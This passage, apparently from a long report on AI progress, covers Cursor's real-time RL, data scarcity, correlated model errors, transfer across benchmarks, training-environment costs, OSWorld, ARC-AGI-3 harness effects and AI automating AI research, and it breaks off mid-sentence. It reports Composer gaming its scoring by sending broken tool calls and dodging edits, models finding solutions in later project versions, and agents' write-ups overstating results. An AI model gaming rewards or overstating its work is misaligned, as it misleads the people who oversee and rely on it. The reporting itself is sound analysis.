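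The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from the model making fewer bad ones.

Composer, Cursor's agent, does longer jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts users' reactions into scores and adjusts all the model's parameters. Before releasing the new version, Cursor tests whether it has become worse in some unexpected way. In a trial of Composer 1.5 that compared versions on real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%.

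These gains are small, but everyone who uses the tool gets them at once. Composer learns what programmers in general tend to accept. A single user cannot teach it much, because the scores are so noisy that Cursor needs very large batches to see any progress.

The model also learned to exploit the scoring rules. Cursor initially discarded examples in which Composer had sent a broken command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no bad score for them. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Engineers noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the rule. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, where cheating simply produces a higher score.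 But real users did not prevent either trick, and engineers had to fix the scoring both times.

Cursor also gets unusually quick feedback, with most users reacting within an hour. The company expects reactions to become less frequent as agents take on longer jobs, although users will then be judging complete results. An agent that planned clinical trials might not get its first score for years.

### Running out of text

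Records of use are becoming more valuable partly because developers have already used so much of the public web. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that high-quality text would run out before 2026. In 2024 they revised the paper, *Will we run out of data?*, estimating that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens and that the largest models would have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. Their estimate moved later partly because carefully filtered web pages proved to be good training material, and because models can benefit from training on the same text several times. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of that stock. If the largest training sets doubled every year from 2025, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2028.

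Silver and Sutton wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025) that developers had used, or would soon use, most of the data sources that could still improve a strong model. Yet within a year and a half, models had saturated FrontierMath's top level. The shortage of new human text did not stop progress in mathematics, where models can produce their own practice material.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, is an early example of using synthetic data, which a model produces instead of a person. It started from around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software. The synthetic data was useful because the software could reject every wrong proof.

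Synthetic data without such a check can make a model worse. The next model learns the errors in the previous one's output, and rare subjects tend to disappear. If a subject fills one page in 20,000 and a model writes 10,000 pages in the same proportions, there is a 61% chance that none of them mentions the subject. In that case, a model trained only on those pages can't learn about it. Developers can mix in human text to prevent this or, if they know which subjects are missing, ask the model to write about them.

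Private data is the other large reserve. Companies hold emails, contracts, medical records and engineering drawings that were never on the public web, and a developer needs each owner's permission to use them. Cursor's customers generate trillions of tokens, which is comparable to a pretraining set, but the model wrote much of that text, so the new information is mainly in how people responded. Private data would probably help most with the unwritten or unpublished office knowledge that models lack, but its owners have the strongest reasons to keep it from competitors.

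### The era of experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argue that learning from experience will make up for a shortage of text and also let models go beyond what people know. A model that imitates people can become competent at what people already do, but new theorems and inventions are by definition missing from human data. Relying on human judges limits a model in a similar way. If experts score proposed experiments in advance, the model won't learn to propose good experiments that experts wrongly dismiss.

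Silver and Sutton therefore want scores to come from measured results, and they call such scores grounded rewards. A person who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, which is a better score than an expert's opinion of the recipe. They imagine a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by spirits. One trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and an AI that couldn't do the same would repeat whatever people of its time believed.

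The proposed agents would learn over months or years instead of starting over in each conversation. They would act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as text, and might reason in forms more efficient than human language. A user would still set the goal. If the goal were "improve my fitness", a second network might build a score from heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust it if the user was unhappy with the results.

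Reinforcement learning systems had already beaten people at Go, poker and StarCraft, but they were confined to simulators with precise scores. Language models gave AI breadth, but it lost the ability to discover things for itself. Silver and Sutton expect that agents that use computers will have both breadth and the ability to make discoveries.

The mathematical results of 2026 support what "Welcome to the Era of Experience" says about discovery. But a formal proof has a precise score, like a game of Go, so success there is little evidence of what will happen in the open-ended world. The paper's own examples show how much harder that is. A science agent meant to reduce global warming would learn from measured carbon dioxide levels. It would wait years for a useful reading, and then could not easily tell its own effect from that of a recession. Another example uses step counts, which arrive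 daily, but a user could meet every target and still seriously injure a knee. Composer found loopholes in a much simpler score, even though the product's engineers were watching closely.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes reinforcement learning with no pretraining or human data. This goes further than the 2025 essay, in which AlphaProof starts from human proofs and a little human data guides a lot of independent learning. If it works, the supply of text will no longer matter. The company will also have to find another source for the breadth that language models got from human writing.

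### Learning after release

An agent that improves over years needs continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release. Most chatbots instead rely on software that saves facts from earlier conversations as notes and puts them back into the context window when they seem relevant. This works well for a fact, such as a client's preference for invoices on Fridays, but less well for a skill that takes practice. The model also has to process the notes again each time it uses them.

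Changing the parameters would make the learning last, but it can also damage old skills, which researchers call forgetting. The same parameters serve many purposes, so adjusting them for new material may spoil something else, much as common tasks erased rare ones in the small models Huang and colleagues trained. The obvious remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which requires keeping the old ones.

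*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) explains how Bosch used models to predict when machines would need maintenance, although it could not keep all of its sensor data. Over five years, the company had to cover 25 product configurations, with older ones still in production. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on new data or a separate model for each configuration. This is a large practical gain, but on a narrow problem. Bosch knew exactly which older configurations to test after each update, while nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do and might forget.

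Robots also need some ability to keep learning after training. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model that predicts the results of a robot's actions and corrects itself during planning, for instance when an object weighs less than expected. This kind of correction is still far more limited than accumulating skills over a career.

At least one large developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, seems to regard the general problem as unsolved. According to a transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting attributed to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, continual learning is at the centre of the company's research (EconoTimes, *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research*, 2026). DeepSeek had not confirmed that the transcript was genuine.

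Letting each customer's copy learn separately would also make the copies more expensive to run. The chips would have to read a different set of parameters for each copy, which would remove much of the saving from serving users in batches. Developers can reduce this cost by training a small set of extra parameters for each customer and leaving the rest unchanged. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. The more these copies differ, the harder it becomes to combine what they have learned by averaging, and a company may not want to share what its copy has learned with competitors.

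### Shared mistakes

Copies that share everything they know also share their misconceptions, so asking a thousand copies is not like asking a thousand people. Statisticians can express the loss as a number of independent opinions. If n advisers are equally reliable and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is r, averaging their estimates is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

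independent ones. The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes.

| Advisers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.4, even a million advisers are no more useful than two and a half independent ones. When copies of one model are given the same question, their answers differ only because tokens are chosen partly at random, so their correlation may be even higher.

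Checking a model's answer with another company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one collection of benchmark results and 71 on another, and found that models often chose the same wrong answer. Two related Meta models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87%, despite having no publicly stated connection. That is hard to explain unless they have something substantial in common.

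More accurate models also had more errors in common, which is worrying for anyone who wants strong models to check each other. Part of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. As models improve, those mistakes may account for a growing share of the remaining "errors", and good models will all miss those questions in the same way.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used 46 graduate-level science questions to test whether models answer inconsistently when they share a mistake. All four models tested got six of the questions wrong. When GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong option, each usually repeated it when asked again, so asking again would usually not have revealed the mistake. The sample is tiny, and one comparison, based on 12 questions, was not statistically significant.

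Voting among models helps less when they make the same errors. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models can outvote a strong one even when their errors are independent, but in this test the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Law students might well choose the same wrong options too, so the same figure for students would help in judging how unusual 87% is.

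At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study takes as a sign that the group collectively had the answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 15 random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

The study recommends improving individual models or checking answers against sources instead of relying on consensus. A proof checker, a laboratory measurement or the text of a statute is independent of a model's misconceptions. A model that grades another model's work may well share them, which makes AI judges less reliable for scoring tasks that software can't check.

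Models do differ a great deal on some tasks. On the eye charts, for example, a Gemini user would have gained a lot by also asking GPT. People share blind spots too, as the long hunt for the elliptic-curve joke sentence showed.

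## How ability spreads to new tasks

Copying a model spreads the skills it already has but doesn't add new ones. A model can become good at a new kind of task in two ways. Training on one subject may also improve it at others, which researchers call transfer. Or developers may find each weak area in turn, build practice material for it and train the model on that.

Either route can produce a model that is good at many things, but the costs are very different. Suppose a developer wants to raise a model's scores by 10 points in each of 20 fields. One round of training adds 10 points in the field it covers and a fraction t of that in each of the other 19. If the gains simply add up, the number of rounds the developer needs is

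20 / (1 + 19t)

| Effect of one round on each other field | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| Gains 5 points | 1.9 |
| Gains 1 point | 6.9 |
| Gains half a point | 10.3 |
| No effect | 20 |
| Loses 0.2 points | 32.3 |

A gain of half a point would almost halve the developer's work, and a loss of 0.2 points would add about 60% to it. Both changes are too small to notice on most benchmarks.

### A common factor in the scores

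Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Psychologists noticed the same pattern in human test scores in 1904. The simplest model of it is

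score = loading × general ability + specific part

The loading belongs to the benchmark and measures how strongly its scores depend on general ability. The specific part is whatever else affects one model's score on one benchmark, including luck. If scores and general ability are on scales with a standard deviation of 1, and the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, give a correlation of 0.72. General ability then accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the first benchmark's scores and 64% in the second's. (Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much the models' scores differ.)

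The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166, relies on the same idea. It puts 41 benchmarks on one scale, although few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the models that have taken more than one. If models that score 80% on an old test tend to score 30% on a new one, then a model that scored 30% on the new test and never took the old one is at about the same level as a model that scored 80% on the old test. The index can therefore compare models released years apart, even after the strongest ones have saturated the older tests.

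Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what is left once this general ability is removed. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variance between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remainder as possible. The first sum, or component, captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the top level of FrontierMath.

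The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at office work and operating a computer but poor at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The analyst couldn't name this combination until a colleague recognized it as Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

The first component leaves half of the variance unexplained, and some of that half is noise rather than specialised skill. Many models also lacked scores on some benchmarks, so the analyst had to estimate the missing scores from those of similar models.

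### A Chinese-language test with weaker correlations

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, found much less of a common factor. They tested 304 models, including some from outside China such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on Chinese-language questions in 22 areas, from medicine and law to tool use. Nearly half of the 207,843 questions were new, because most earlier Chinese benchmarks had become too easy to separate the best models.

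The average correlation between two areas was just 0.26. Professional subjects had correlations of 0.54 to 0.61 with each other, but a model's skill in them was a poor guide to its general reasoning or language. If every pair of areas had a correlation of 0.26, the first component would capture

(1 + 21 × 0.26) / 22 ≈ 29%

of the variance, compared with about half in Epoch AI's data.

Training can produce narrow gains. Models specialised for work as agents averaged 74.8 on tool use, compared with 62.4 for general commercial models, but they scored slightly lower on language (73.5 against 75.6), and the two groups were almost level overall. Fang and colleagues attribute the tool-use advantage mainly to format. The agent models had trained on the exact way of calling tools that the test used, while the general models lost marks for wordy answers or for not using a tool in the required form.

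The study's other main argument, that modern models are highly specialised, is less convincing. The paper ranked the models three times, giving extra weight to general, professional and reasoning skills in turn. Gemini 3 Pro fell from first to twelfth, and the average model's rank varied by 11.4 places, compared with about 5 on older Chinese benchmarks. But 11.4 places is less than 4% of a list of 304. The weights matter to a company choosing between the top few models, though a model near the top of one list was rarely near the bottom of another.

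Some of the disagreement with Epoch AI may come from which models each team compared. Epoch AI warns that correlations look higher when a benchmark's results span many years, and one of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Four invented models show why this matters:

| Model | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 20 | 30 |
| Old B | 30 | 20 |
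| New C | 70 | 80 |
| New D | 80 | 70 |

Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and law scores is 0.92, because the new models beat the old ones in both subjects. ReLE's models also differed greatly in size, which should have raised its correlations in the same way. The choice of models is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

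### Why models improve at everything at once

A strong common factor in models' scores would not prove that skills transfer. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce almost the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they do so because customers want a model that can do everything.

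Anthropic's latest release is a good example of the difficulty. Claude Fable 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares them on tests of very different skills:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 73.4% |
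| Controlling a simulated robot (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, with tools) | 65.6% | 74.2% |

Either an improvement in general ability or separate teams each working on a different row would produce a table like this. The uneven gains don't show which happened, because tests differ in how much a given improvement in ability changes the score, and a model that scores 65.6% on an exam has less room to improve than one that scores 27.6%.

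Epoch AI treats the Claude component as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents but made no similar effort in mathematics, and its models were not exceptional there. Later, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 led in software engineering. This also supports the contingent world, since a single ability behind both subjects should have put one company ahead in both.

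Progress could still be fast in the contingent world. Developers have the money to train models on an enormous number of tasks, and Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to how many they could cover. But progress would stay broad only while developers kept paying for training in each field.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

An experiment can distinguish transfer from the effects of broad training. Researchers train a copy of a model on a single subject, then test both the copy and the original on other subjects. Any difference in their results must come from the extra training.

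In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities.

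The method of training mattered as much as the subject. Huan and colleagues found that training a model on its own attempts left most of its internal workings for other subjects intact. Imitation pulled the model towards someone else's way of writing and changed much more of those workings.

Gains from reinforcement learning transfer better to some subjects than to others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues collected 92,000 checkable problems in six fields for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when they trained on other fields. They made meaningful gains at logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables only when they trained on the field itself. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to pretraining data, which contains much more mathematics, code and science than material from the other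 three fields.

If that explanation is right, training in one field helps a model use what it has already learned about another, but helps much less where it has learned little. Transfer would be weakest for the rare skills that models are already worst at, and developers would have to train those directly. Both experiments used open models far smaller than today's frontier models, in which transfer may be stronger.

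For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training environments. One founder told them that mathematics problems are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. This is one person's impression, and the founder sells environments.

### How developers build a training environment

Developers who can't rely on transfer have to build practice material for each weak area. Take an environment for spreadsheet work, which might go through these stages:

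1. Engineers build a working copy of a spreadsheet program and fill it with realistic data. A copy behaves the same way on every attempt and can serve thousands of attempts at once. SemiAnalysis reports that a replica of a website often costs about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000.
2. People who know the work write tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region from raw sales data. Each task needs a grader, which here is a program that compares the model's table with a correct one. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and one replica can support hundreds of them.
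3. Testers look for ways to get a high score without doing the work. In some programming environments, models found the solution by looking at later versions of the project. Builders usually need many rounds to close such loopholes.
4. The builders adjust the difficulty so that some attempts succeed and others fail, and look for a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 2%, a model has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128.
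5. The developer trains the model on the tasks. It may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. By then the model may have begun to solve some of the tasks that were impossible for it at the start.

The company Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. With 300 tasks, the cheapest and most expensive versions of the spreadsheet environment would compare like this:

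| | Cheap version | Expensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Writing 300 tasks | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Computing for training | $720,000 | $720,000 |
| Total | $800,000 | $1,620,000 |

The expensive environment costs eleven times as much to build, but the total cost only doubles. A developer that buys bad tasks to save money therefore risks wasting a much larger sum on computing. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many replicas are buggy websites, hastily written with AI and useless for training.

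The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $900,000 each before computing costs, $1 billion would buy about 1,100 of the expensive kind. That is almost five for each of the 232 activities in the American list of work activities, but only one for every 13 of the roughly 14,000 skills in the European list. Whether the budget is enough depends on how much practice at one skill helps with related skills, so even the second route needs some transfer. Builders seem to know this, as one researcher said that the tasks in an environment should resemble each other and draw on common skills.

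The interviewees said that maintaining quality while making more tasks was a bigger constraint than money, because someone has to manage the experts who write the tasks and check that they haven't used a chatbot to write them. The first environments covered mathematics and code, which are easy to check. The interviewees expected the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

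### Learning to use a computer

Using a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing is one of the clearest examples of a weakness that developers set out to remove. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites to train and develop ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 sites would have cost $6 million, very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

The usual test has been OSWorld, a set of short tasks in ordinary programs, such as switching on the "Do Not Track" setting in the Chrome browser. A program then checks the state of the computer. Steel.dev records that in the original paper, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. Stanford HAI's survey put the best agent at about 66% by early 2026. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which uses a revised version of the test, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and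 the best specialised system at 90.2%.

These scores are well above the original human baseline, but they measure more than skill at using a graphical interface. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and that an agent can do another 30% largely by writing scripts instead of clicking. Better programming alone would therefore raise the score. This is a kind of transfer, similar to how the coding agents handled Brainfuck by writing Python. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, so the highest score an agent can honestly reach may be close to 90%.

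The test's developers published a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), in June. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original ones. In one task, the agent has to claim expenses through an old company website. It must follow a PDF guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through emails and bank records, and recover missing employee details from an earlier report. During the task, a new email changes what the agent should do, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

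Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified but only 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the best result at launch. It was competent at individual steps, and few failures came from clicking in the wrong place or writing bad code. Agents forgot conditions the user had set, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

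Opus 4.8's skill at two-minute tasks transferred only partly to long ones, even within the same programs. But checking one's work and asking when in doubt are useful in almost any job. If developers train a model to do these things in an expenses system, those habits may carry over far better than knowledge of where its buttons are when the model moves to a hospital's booking system.

Scores on the new test rose quickly. Besides the percentage of tasks completed in full, Epoch AI records a partial score, the average share of a task's checkpoints that an agent passes. Steel.dev lists two later results that include both figures:

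| System | Partial score | Completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, at launch | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for its run. Simular, which reported its own result, helped write the benchmark.

In November, Anthropic published partial scores on a newer version, OSWorld 2.1, without the tasks that need the internet. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, Opus 5.5 87.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% on this version, up from 77.9% on the earlier one. About half of the apparent rise from 77.9% to Fable 5.2's 89.3% therefore came from the change in the test. A model with a partial score of 89.3% could also still leave many tasks unfinished. Simular's agent passed nearly three-quarters of the checkpoints but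 left more than 70% of the tasks unfinished.

### When the surrounding software causes the weakness

Sometimes a model fails at a task it already has the ability to do. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the games in March. Each game was designed by hand, and a player has to find out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. Frontier models could barely play at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

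GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, which puzzled its developers because it had already solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

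OpenAI kept the model the same but changed two settings to match how it runs the model in its own products. One kept the reasoning from earlier moves. The other, called compaction, summarised a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

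François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that developers' use of different settings raised a problem of fairness between companies, but that he could live with it "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." ARC Prize now publishes results from both its standard harness and one that uses the developer's own memory features. It keeps the standard harness to give every model the same conditions, and because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

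GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that keeping notes was most of the remaining difficulty. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 17.5% at a low one. Given a good memory, it also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Once frontier models understood how a game worked, they usually played about as efficiently as people or more so, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

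By November 20, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models near 100% on the games and many others that could still hardly play them. The table's two older benchmarks are static puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
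| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, have almost equal scores on the still puzzles, but their scores on the games are 70 points apart. Learning to solve the grids did not teach Inkling to explore. Some of the gap may again come from the harness, since the highest scores in the list probably depend on the developers' own memory features, and Thinking Machines, a smaller company, may not have had any.

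### Tasks that nobody has trained for

If ability is mostly general, models with a high score on the Capabilities Index should immediately do well at a kind of task that is new to every developer. If developers have been adding skills one by one, even the best models should do badly at it until somebody builds an environment for it, and then improve fast.

Epoch AI proposes testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual, to see whether its scores follow the general factor. But only the developers know what their models were trained on, so outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models fail them, so a collection of famous new benchmarks would make transfer look weaker than it is.

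A benchmark's first results are a reasonable proxy for how well ability spreads to new tasks, because a model finished before the test came out can't have practised on it. Agents first scored 12% on OSWorld, whose tasks took about two minutes, and 21% on its successor, whose tasks took more than an hour and a half. They had clearly gained some ability that carried over to harder tasks, though developers had been training them heavily in that field.

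Models that were already good at mathematics and code first scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness that held back GPT-5.6 probably held them back too, so the low scores may not show a failure of transfer. The later rise to 100% does not show that transfer succeeded either, because ARC Prize had published 25 of the games and a developer could have built thousands of similar ones for practice. OpenAI's best evidence of transfer is a single run of *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended, in which the model beat a randomly generated challenge. But the original *Slay the Spire* had been popular for years, so the training data probably included a great deal about how to play it.

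A stronger test would use games unlike those in ARC-AGI-3, which have no element of chance and a fixed goal for each level. Testers could turn on GPT-6.2's memory features and have it play games that no developer had seen, with dice, opponents or changing goals. A high score would be hard to explain by practice on similar material.

Developers could also leave every computer-use environment out of one training run, keep everything else the same and test the resulting model on OSWorld 2.0. If it did almost as well as one trained with those environments, the hundreds of replica websites would have added very little.

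## AI systems that help to build better AI systems

Developers could afford to repair many more weaknesses if AI did most of the repair work. People who expect unevenness to disappear often rely on this possibility, as Toner pointed out. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI does more of the work of AI research.
2. AI research therefore goes faster.
3. Faster research produces better methods, which repair the weaknesses that models still have, including those outside research.

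The improved models can then do more of the research, and the cycle repeats, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Each step could fail separately. AI could write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its next discovery. Even if discoveries came twice as fast, they might not make a model better at planning a child's summer activities.

### Step 1: AI does more of the research

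Thinking of new methods is a small part of AI research. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, from September 2026, sorts the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. In January, the company's researchers used agents mainly to write code. By August they used them more in every phase, especially for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote.

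OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on November 18, estimates how often agents finish, without human help, the tasks researchers give them. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

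Doubling an agent's low success rate can save a researcher more time than one might expect. For example, a researcher might delegate a task that takes three hours by hand, spend half an hour checking the agent's result, and redo every failure from scratch. At a 23% success rate, this takes an average of 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 ≈ 2.8 hours, barely less than doing the task by hand. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, which is 1.4 times as fast as working by hand.

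The agents' success also varied greatly with the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, they succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not be due only to better models.

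A change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect on the success rate. If half of a team's tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the agents would succeed on 52% of them. If the team learned to delegate four monitoring tasks for every serving task, the same model would succeed on 68%. Changes in the mix could also bias the rate downward, because OpenAI found in September that researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer tasks than before.

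For step 1, it matters little whether the models improved or researchers got better at using them, since the agents finish more of the work either way. The larger problem is that the success rate covers only delegated tasks, not all research, so a laboratory that delegated only trivial jobs could report a rate of 100%.

Anthropic has published a measure that is closer to a share, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use. The measure weights each task in proportion to the time a person would need. It also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it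 would be too high if Claude overrated its own work.

### Tests of open-ended research

Both companies' figures come from work in which people chose the problems. Two outside studies tested whether agents could do more of the research themselves, and both found that the agents had less trouble with the engineering than with the rest of the research.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found but the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated these results, so a laboratory that relied on the write-ups would have wasted more computing power on follow-up work.

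Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are poor evidence of whether they could have invented it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions to which human researchers had not yet published their answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and developers have since released stronger models.

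OpenAI's own researchers made similar complaints in interviews for the November report, criticising the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas discussed in the interviews that led to GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

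### Step 2: research goes faster

A laboratory can easily count lines of code, but it is much harder to say what they are worth. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the independent evaluation organisation METR, estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output, using a standard formula from economics:

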